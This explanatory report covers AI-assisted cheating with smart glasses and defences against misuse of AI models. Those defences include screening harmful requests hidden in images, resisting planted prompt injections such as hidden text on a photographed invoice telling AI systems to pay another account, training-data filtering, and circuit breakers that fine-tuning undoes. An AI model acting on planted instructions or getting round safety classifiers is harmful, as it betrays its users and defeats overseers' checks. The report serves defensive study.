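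Officials sent three alerts on exam day, which exposed 54 people with phones. Staff found 52 more cases by other means and caught five people using devices, for a total of 111, according to The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026). Of those five, one wore smart glasses, another had a miniature camera and wireless earphones, and three used smartphones, two of them in restrooms.

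The first alert went out at 8:30 a.m., ten minutes before the exam began, and accounted for 31 of the 54 candidates. Some of them may have forgotten to hand in a phone. *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026) reported that the ministry had also posted extra proctors at every site to monitor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, but that only two of a provisional 98 cases were found through Wi-Fi.

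A week later the ministry put the number of smart-device cases at 112, up from 31 in 2025, according to IANS's *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026). Total misconduct cases rose from 279 to 474. More candidates may have tried to cheat, but officials also searched much harder, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise. They also don't show how many cheats went undetected. The ministry could estimate that by sending staff into exam rooms with hidden cameras and counting how many the proctors missed, much as airport authorities test screeners with dummy weapons.

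Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin said before the exam that he could not guarantee that every case would be detected. He resigned within days of the exam, according to Open Magazine's *Why South Korean education minister resigned over exam cheating scandal* (2026). The ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates and plans to use metal detectors and radio-frequency detectors at future exams. Several Chinese provinces also added checks, arranging eyewear inspections for the June 2026 university entrance exam, according to CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026).

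### Bans in courts and workplaces

In July 2026, New York became the first US state to ban smart glasses in all 1,240 of its courts (Moon, 2026, *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses*). The next month, an official memo barred US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents from wearing Meta's glasses while working (Bell, 2026, *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*).

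Some private employers have made similar rules. 정 (2026), in *'커닝 논란' AI 안경⋯착용 금지 美 기업·공공기관 늘어*, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting on several of them. Early in 2026, Southwest Airlines told all its staff that while on duty they must not wear glasses or other devices that can record. It cited customers' privacy and employees' concentration. The cruise company Royal Caribbean restricts smart glasses in places such as public restrooms, medical facilities and casinos. So not all of these bans are meant to keep secrets from AI models, though the same report describes American companies' fears that glasses will send meetings and customers' details to outside AI servers.

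A ban like Southwest's covers any wearable that records, so it is broader than one that names only smart glasses. Neither helps much if supervisors cannot recognise the device. A ban still gives employers clear grounds to discipline anyone they catch, and it may stop people who would otherwise record without thinking. The Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, advises most companies to restrict glasses by place instead of banning them outright. It suggests restricting them in strategy meetings, contract signings and medical facilities, where a supervisor has fewer people to watch.

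### Is any of this new?

One objection is that people could always copy secrets by hand, and have carried small cameras for decades. The TSMC case supports this objection, since everything in the court's account could have been done with phone cameras and human readers. Electronic exam cheating is also old. In 2004, Korean police uncovered groups of students who had sent one another CSAT answers by mobile phone.

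Comparing the amount of work is fairer. Suppose someone wants to copy and use 700 pages of 500 words each. The times below assume that a person writes 25 words a minute, photographs a page in ten seconds, and reads a page carefully in three minutes.

| | Copying by hand | Camera and human reader | Camera and AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the copy | About 230 hours | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |
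| Reading all of it | About 35 hours | About 35 hours | Possibly minutes, with many pages read at once |
| Expertise | The reader must know the subject | The reader must know the subject | The user must know enough to ask and to check |
| Answering one exam question | Usually too slow | Minutes, if an expert is waiting | Often seconds |

Almost all the saving in copying comes from the camera, which is not new. A model saves time on reading and can supply knowledge that the person with the photograph lacks. At half a cent an image, loading 700 pages into Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $3.50. Larger images and long answers would cost more, and someone would still need to check important figures.

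How much a model helps a thief depends on whether the thief already has someone who can understand the stolen material. Tokyo Electron makes etching equipment and employs people who understand it. A model might have saved them time, but they could use the photographs without one. A candidate who cheats in an exam lacks the knowledge it tests. Before models could read a photographed question and answer it, the candidate needed an expert who was free at that hour and willing to break the law, and who might later confess. A group could share one expert, but every extra member was another person who might talk. Rented glasses connected to a model remove the need for an accomplice, so many people can cheat separately and investigators have no ring to uncover.

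Han's method still took skill. It needed a camera hidden in stationery and a modified calculator, and Han spoke of having practised. Glasses need far less preparation but are easier to notice.

The objection is mostly right about theft by insiders with expert buyers, partly right about opportunists, and mostly wrong about exams. A visitor who photographed a whiteboard of unfamiliar equations once had to find a specialist to learn whether it was worth anything. A model can now give a first opinion the same evening, so secrets that few passers-by could understand are less safe than they were.

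### What it costs to keep cameras out

Controlled rooms still work where people enforce the rules. Governments have staff read their most secret papers in special rooms, after leaving their phones at the door.

Doing the same for a national exam takes many people. The authorities deployed about 75,000 proctors and 8,400 additional staff for the CSAT's 551,864 applicants, according to IANS's *South Korea* (2026). That is roughly one staff member for every seven applicants.

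The law also limits what those staff can do. Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal* that South Korea bans jamming electronic signals and that supervisors cannot search a candidate's belongings without consent. Officials thought thermal cameras were unlikely to be used because of privacy concerns. One teacher told the Korea Times that blocking wireless signals would be more direct than inspecting glasses, but might cut off the network schools need to run the exam.

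Inspections also burden honest candidates. In *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026), one student with ordinary horn-rimmed glasses said he was anxious about being wrongly suspected. Another said the rules changed so often that week that he didn't know what to pack. A third wore contact lenses to avoid the inspection. If half the applicants wore glasses and inspectors wrongly suspected one wearer in a thousand, about 276 honest candidates would face extra questioning on the day of a high-stakes exam. The ministry's count of people caught using devices included one with smart glasses.

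An exam board can accept these burdens because it needs to protect the questions only until the exam is over, whereas a company may need to protect the same files every working day for years. The board can also cancel a cheat's result months later, and the government has said it will extend the exam ban for cheats from one year to as many as ten. A company can't reverse the leak of a trade secret, because a competitor that has read it still has the information even if someone goes to prison.

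Employees also open those files away from their desks. The TSMC photographs came from a meeting room where an employee could meet an outsider, and from an engineer's home, where the company could not search anyone. To prevent both, TSMC would have had to let engineers open 2-nanometre files only in rooms it controlled. Its engineers would then have had to go in to work whenever they needed one of those files, even to fix a fault in the middle of the night.

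## Can harmful requests and hostile instructions be screened out when they arrive as pictures or sound?

A company that offers a model to the public has two screening tasks. The model should refuse users' harmful requests. It should also ignore instructions that strangers have planted in the material it reads, as in the job applicant's CV, and still finish the user's task.

A filter can recognise a request for malware mostly by its content. Planted instructions are harder to recognise, because "forward this file to the accountant" is a normal request from a user but an attack if a stranger put it in an email. The difference is who wrote the words, and pictures often don't show that. For example, one screenshot can contain the user's notes, a web page and an advertisement, without marking the source of each.

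### Filters that read only typed text

A common safeguard is a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into safe and unsafe. It runs before the main model and blocks inputs it labels unsafe. Some classifiers accept only text, so they never receive the words in a picture.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested classifiers on 100 harmful requests, once as typed text and once as images of the same words. Two text-only classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests but none of the images. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, blocked 99 in either form. The text-only classifiers also let through every harmless image, so making them stricter would not have helped.

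A provider can easily overlook this gap because the main model may refuse the request itself. When Zhang and colleagues sent the images to InternVL3-8B, the system refused 100 of them with the image-reading classifier and 91 with a text-only one, but the model made all 91 of those refusals itself. Pixtral-12B, which refuses less often, gave harmful answers to 60% of the images with no classifier, about 60% with either text-only classifier, and 2% with the image-reading one.

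### Converting everything to text

A provider can keep its text filter and run it on a transcript of each image or recording. The filter then misses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as a picture without words, a tone of voice or background noise. Because it checks only the transcript, it can also fail when the transcriber and the main model read the same picture differently. Recognition programs vary widely on tilted and badly lit photographs. Transcription also delays the main model's start, and its errors can cause false alarms as well as misses.

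Some defences, such as ECSO, use a caption, a written description of the image. ECSO checks the model's answer for harm and, if it finds any, has the model answer again from a caption instead of the image. When Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO on disguised requests, its largest benefit was a 63-point drop in harmful answers, but in that test they had given the check the plain request behind the disguise, which a real defender would not have. When the check had only the disguised version, the benefit fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The disguise was in the typed text, next to an unrelated picture, so this result is little evidence of how well captions describe images. It shows that published figures for such defences can depend heavily on how researchers test them.

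### Classifiers that take images and sound directly

A classifier that receives the image itself loses no information to transcription and can assess the words and picture together. Inputs that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, a photograph of a house and a question about when people are usually out could together help a burglar. Conversely, a photograph of a wound may look alarming without the accompanying question about first aid.

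*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) describes PerceptGuard, a classifier that scores all the inputs together. On a set of harmless inputs chosen because one part looks unsafe, its false-alarm rate was 13.55 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative. PerceptGuard was trained on written explanations but produces only a score, so it avoids the delay of classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents a classifier of that slower kind, which covers text, images, video and audio.

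False alarms deserve as much attention as misses, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Real classifiers can do much worse on hard cases. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues for typed text, WildGuard caught every harmful request but also blocked about 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 caught fewer harmful requests, but blocked only about 10 of 100 suspicious-looking harmless requests and 1 of 100 ordinary ones.

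Providers sometimes accept extra false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the classifiers guarding against cyberattacks will keep blocking some harmless and borderline uses, because the model's own hacking skills had improved. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's safety tests.)

The main model's own refusals involve the same trade-off, but the recent figures are better. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, responded safely to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for its predecessor. OpenAI separately tests harmful requests that combine text and images, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally handled them more safely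 than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Astra did worse only on hateful content, and that decline was not statistically significant.

### Checking answers and internal activity

A check on the model's answer does not depend on how the request arrived, because instructions for making a weapon look the same whether the user typed the question or photographed it. But some harm doesn't show in the output. A payment to a thief, for example, looks like any other payment. Checking the output also means either delaying the answer until there is enough of it to judge, or cutting it off after the user has seen part of it. For its image generator, OpenAI uses a monitor that examines all the text and images going in, then the finished picture before the user sees it.

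A provider can also examine the vectors that the model computes as it processes the input. This adds little delay because the model computes them anyway, but only someone who can run the model on their own computers can do it. The choice of layer also matters, because in the small model that Shi studied, words in an image became decodable only in the last third of the layers, so checking an earlier layer could miss them.

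Some researchers also change this internal activity. When a model refuses a typed request, its vectors shift in a characteristic direction. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that pushing the vectors further in that direction also made models safer with images and video, with negligible extra computation. The effect varied in strength between models and layers. The models also refused too many safe inputs, which a correction reduced but did not eliminate.

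### How often planted instructions still work

Test results for prompt injection have improved quickly. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests in which attackers repeatedly tried to plant instructions that the model would obey. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model reasoned before acting.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
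|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Using a web browser | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

For coding and screen control, the safeguards are what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser tests add a second check, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. The browser figures combine attacks in screenshots with attacks in page text, so they do not show which kind worked better.

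Models used to be much more vulnerable to attacks through a graphical screen than in coding tasks. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding test, but a single attempt through a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Opus 5 does about equally well in both settings. Smaller models are still weaker on graphical screens. Pogorelec reports that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a test from the security company Gray Swan was in graphical computer use.

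Anthropic's probes also appear to work less well in screen control than in coding. In coding tests with Opus 4.8, they stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 28% in screen-control tests. The tests used different tasks, so images may not explain the whole difference. The figures for Opus 5 are too uncertain to compare, because all its screen-control failures came from one of the 14 scenarios.

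The zero for browsers comes from 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

The result is good evidence that the failure rate is low, but not that it is zero. However, these tests give attackers more attempts and more knowledge of the target than most real attackers have.

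In OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic reports a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 on a smaller Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks. The rate for Sol on that set was 20.0%, so the smaller set may be easier to resist, and the figures for Astra and Opus 5 are not directly comparable.

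There is much less evidence on sound. Both companies say their Gray Swan tests cover coding, tools and computer use, and neither mentions recordings. An agent that summarises voicemail or joins video calls processes whatever anyone says there, and these figures do not measure how well it would resist a spoken instruction.

How material reaches a model can also matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. Pasted text is part of the user's message, which normally contains the instructions a model should follow. A photographed letter that the user attaches may cause the same problem.

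### Designs that assume an attack will get through

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C reached a similar conclusion that month. Some engineers therefore assume that hostile input will get through, and build agents that limit what it can do.

CaMeL, a design from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the work between two models and ordinary software. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails, web pages or pictures that the task involves. When a step needs information from this material, a second model, which cannot use tools, reads it and returns a value, such as a date.

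The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program's steps and labels each value with its origin. Before each tool use, it checks the labels against rules about where data may go and stops any step that would break a rule. The program has separate slots for data, which David C found that language models lack. Something in a picture can therefore change the value in a slot but cannot add a step.

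*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits the programs and networks an agent can reach. If a sandbox lets the agent send email, a planted instruction can still make it send a secret in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the contents came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a weakness in CaMeL's use of restricted Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. It recommends a simpler language, designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions.

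### Paying a photographed invoice

Suppose Dana, who keeps the accounts at a bakery, photographs a paper invoice and asks an agent to pay it to Northfield Flour, a regular supplier. The planning model reads Dana's sentence but not the photograph, and it writes three steps:

1. Look up Northfield Flour's bank account in the bakery's list of suppliers.
2. Get the amount due from the photograph, as a number.
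3. Pay that amount to that account.

The bakery requires the account for any payment to come from its supplier list. Someone has added small print to the bottom of the invoice instructing AI systems to pay a different account. This may fool the model that reads the photograph, but that model can only return a number for the amount. It cannot make a payment or change where step 1 looks for the account. If the plan had taken the account number from the photograph, the interpreter would have labelled its source and blocked the payment. The money goes to Northfield Flour even though no filter recognised the attack. A spoken instruction in a voicemail would fail for the same reason.

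The same rules block some legitimate work. If the supplier is new and its account number appears only on the invoice, the agent cannot pay until Dana checks the number and adds it to the list. If Dana asks the agent to do whatever a letter says, the planning model cannot write the steps because it has not read the letter. The bakery could let Dana approve exceptions, but someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them.

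CaMeL also treats all user input as trusted. If Dana copies the text of a letter into the request, the planning model treats any instructions in it as Dana's own. And if Dana asks for help with a fraud, nothing in CaMeL blocks the request, so the provider still needs its classifiers and the model's refusals.

The design also cannot tell whether the invoice is accurate. If someone has changed £480 to £4,800, the agent pays the right company the wrong amount, as it could if it misread a blurred figure. The bakery could have the agent ask Dana about any amount over £1,000, or compare the amount with the original order, but the comparison works only if the agent has a reliable record of the order. If Dana asks only how much the bakery owes, the agent reports £4,800 without taking any action that a rule could block, and Dana may then pay it by hand.

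## Can dangerous knowledge be kept from a model by withholding it?

Screening happens when material reaches the model. A developer can act earlier by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user who gets past the model's refusals then gains little, because the model lacks the knowledge. But the user can supply that knowledge as context, and a photograph of a page may be enough.

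### Information hazards

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of Bostrom's categories bear on what a developer should withhold from a model. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to start working even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts are dangerous.

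Removing documents works best against data hazards, such as genetic sequences. A sequence is long and arbitrary, so a model that has never seen it can't easily work it out. A general idea is harder to withhold, because a capable model may arrive at it from ordinary science. Removing documents can also create an attention hazard, because the discarded set would show people which documents to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) therefore released the models and code from *Deep Ignorance*, their study of this kind of filtering, but kept their filtered dataset private.

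### Two filters

The researchers came from EleutherAI (a group that builds and studies open-weight models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, came from a mixture with more scientific papers. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference in what they knew came from the filtering.

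The researchers filtered for proxy knowledge rather than weapons instructions. Proxy knowledge is biology that is fairly harmless in itself but that someone would need before attempting anything dangerous. Experts had already labelled 24,453 scientific papers of this kind.

The first filter was a blocklist. A language model picked technical terms out of the labelled papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that appeared much more often in those papers than in general biology. The list included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. This is a plain text search, so it takes little compute to run on more than 400 million documents. In one test the filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of its flags were correct.

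The second filter was a small classifier that read the flagged documents and cleared the harmless ones. Running both filters on all the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The "strong filter" used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treated the web documents the same way but added the classifier for the annealing documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

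### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of biology questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%. Many of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they hid the choices from the model and checked which of the four answers it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

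| Model | Biology, choices shown | Biology, choices hidden | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the choices were shown, perhaps because some clues remained in the answers or some knowledge got past the filters. Their general scores, averaged over four standard tests, barely fell.

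Even the unfiltered model was weak in this biology, scoring 53% on the full question set, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. So the experiment shows that filtering can prevent a modest amount of learning in a model of limited ability, with few drawbacks.

### Teaching the subject back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of the labelled papers, including the ones the test questions were based on. The filtered models' scores improved but remained lower than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

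That is still only about 1/1,800 of the original training. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Renting them would cost about a hundred dollars, and an attacker could easily run them for longer. Good material is more expensive. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and an attacker might find truly dangerous material harder to assemble than this proxy.

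Filters also protect less when the excluded material is easy to get. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of the capabilities that the exclusion was meant to limit.

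Filtering training data seems to work better for withholding facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also examined a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. When a prompt included several examples of harmful answers, this model scored 0.85 out of 1 for harmful compliance, compared with 0.67 for its unfiltered counterpart. The researchers suspect that removing documents affects a model's ability to explain a laboratory method, which requires precise knowledge, but not its ability to be abusive, which requires very little.

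### The open-book test

The most serious limit appeared when the researchers gave the models the missing knowledge. They took 1,000 abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) from the labelled set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They gave the models only the question in the closed-book version, and added the abstract, which contained the answer, in the open-book version.

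The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract. When given the abstract, it came close to the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the work. A small gap remained, possibly because the best answers draw on both the text and what a model already knows. Filtering had removed facts about biology but left the model able to read, reason and pick out an answer, because it learns those skills from all kinds of text.

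The test was easy because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial given the abstract, so each answer required only one short passage. A long project would require combining many sources, noticing where they conflict and filling in what they leave out. A filtered model might fall further behind on that kind of work, but this experiment does not measure how far.

### From a typed abstract to a photograph

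The models in this experiment accepted only text. Extending the result to photographs requires the further assumption that a model gets nearly the same usable text from a photograph as from typed input.

For a legible page, the premise is sound, because the best recent models read and use photographed text almost as well as typed text.

A user can also transcribe the photograph with a separate small model on a laptop and paste the text into the filtered model. Apart from any transcription errors, this reproduces the open-book test, and it works even if the filtered model cannot accept images.

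The premise fails for photographs that don't contain the answer. Suppose a student photographs a flask that has turned cloudy and asks what went wrong. The picture shows only a symptom, and the model has to know what it means. A filtered model could probably still help with a common problem like contamination, which general biology texts cover, but it might fail on one that only the removed papers discuss. This is an inference from the design of the filters; O'Brien and colleagues leave experiments on multimodal models to future work.

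### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking tries to stop a model from using a subject at all, even when the facts are in front of it. The developer adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers of a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues used six of the 32 layers. Let h be the vector that a layer originally produced for a piece of text, and h′ the vector it produces with the added weights. The training has two goals:

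- for text on the forbidden subject, make cos(h, h′) ≈ 0, so that the new vector is at right angles to the old one;
- for all other text, keep h′ close to h.

Later layers use the old direction to recognise the subject. When they receive a vector at right angles to it, they can't use the text, and the model's answer breaks down.

Of the defences tested in the open-book experiment, only circuit breakers made filtered models resist answering correctly when the abstract was in their context. In principle, circuit breakers should also work on photographs, because they act inside the model rather than on one input channel. But in the small model Shi studied, words in an image became decodable only in the last third of the layers, so breakers attached to earlier layers might miss them.

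Circuit breakers do not last once someone can change the weights. EleutherAI reports that a little fine-tuning on the biology papers brought a model with circuit breakers back to the unfiltered model's score. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also disabled the breakers quickly, so an attacker needs no biology text to remove them, and a company adapting the model for customer service could do so by accident. Filtered models learned no biology from the Wikipedia text. When the researchers combined biology fine-tuning with the open-book test, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breakers together.

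A provider avoids this problem if it keeps its weights private and does not let users fine-tune the model, but it still has to deal with hostile prompts. The researchers used an automated search to find strings of characters that, placed before a question, made models more likely to answer correctly. On average, filtering resisted these strings better than circuit breakers did.

### Filtering words instead of documents

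Three later methods aim to keep knowledge out of a model more completely or for longer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

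Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or let the model see them without learning to predict them. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

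### Putting knowledge where it can be cut out

Knowledge localisation lets the model learn the subject but confines what it learns to a small part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

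This method handles documents that the classifier misses better than filtering does, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as if it had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The method also slowed learning. In the Wikipedia experiment, the effect was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the computing.

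### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed text. In simplified form, with θ for the weights, L for the prediction error, ∇ for its slope and η for the step size:

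ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

The number c sets the strength of the suppression. With suppression, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore a model with about a billion weights to the unfiltered model's ability to predict such papers. With filtering alone, it took 0.10 million. At three-quarters of a word per token, those amounts are about sixteen long books and one short book.

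The studies give very different impressions of how long filtering lasts:

| Study | Largest model | Fine-tuning that filtering alone withstood | Fine-tuning that the newer method withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | More than 305 million tokens | – |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

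Much of the variation probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested when the model would match the unfiltered one on exam questions, while the other two studies tested when it would predict text on the subject equally well. The models and subjects also differed, so the 305 million figure isn't a general measure of how durable filtering is.

None of the three newer methods is designed to block knowledge supplied in context. Shilov and colleagues expect localisation to have the same weakness as filtering. Token-level filtering changes what the model learns, and one version deliberately still lets it read the forbidden words. Suppression might help more, since it trains a model to handle medical text badly, but Glarou and Jaggi's main experiments measure only prediction and relearning, with no open-book test.

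### Showing a model laboratory work

Difficult biology has always required practical skill that people gain at the bench and seldom write down, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy. This has been a barrier for people who have the papers but no training. A camera may weaken that barrier, because a novice can photograph the result of an experiment and ask a model what to do next.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures whether models have knowledge of this kind. It poses practical virology problems, some with images, and the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list. Experts could use any resource except colleagues and language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of the time beat 94% of them, even in their own specialities.

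A good answer helps a novice only if they can ask for it and act on it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether novices can get good answers in a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

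The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, all the tasks were done on a computer, and none required handling living cells.

### A trial at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same question with people in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Participants were not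 taught how to do the tasks, and the judges did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

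Other measures favoured the model group. In growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

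About 60% of the model group uploaded images for analysis, but people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence about how much images help, because participants chose when to send them, and those whose cells kept dying may have sent more. A trial could isolate the effect of images by giving everyone the same model and letting only half of them upload pictures.

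Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For someone learning a manual technique, a video of a person doing it may help more than advice about a still photograph. The models also often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact materials. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now several generations old, so the trial gives a baseline for the effect but is poor evidence of how much help novices could get in December 2026.

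### Who is still stopped

Withholding dangerous knowledge from a model can hinder people who don't already have the source material. To get around a filter, they have to know what to look for, find it and put it into the model's context. Someone with only a vague intention may never manage the first step, and an unfiltered model could have made all three unnecessary. Facts a model lacks are also harder to extract than facts it has been trained to withhold, which matters because many novices report little trouble with refusals.

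Withholding material from a model helps less when the material is easy to find. If the relevant papers are public, an agent with a search tool can fetch them. *Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote to its 2025 version that the model would add little in that case, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since withdrawn that argument. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) calls it a product of the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien already knew how to program, but by autumn 2026 was getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that ran experiments around the clock. People with access to information still have to read it, apply it and correct their mistakes, and agents can now do much of that work.

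O'Brien concludes that filtering training data is insufficient for open-weight models, and fears that companies treat it as a robust solution. When a commenter questioned that fear, O'Brien cited Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which said it had filtered training data to limit a new model's hacking ability. O'Brien thought the results looked weak. A robust method would have to prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it in context, even after fine-tuning. O'Brien believes this needs new science, not just more of the existing techniques.

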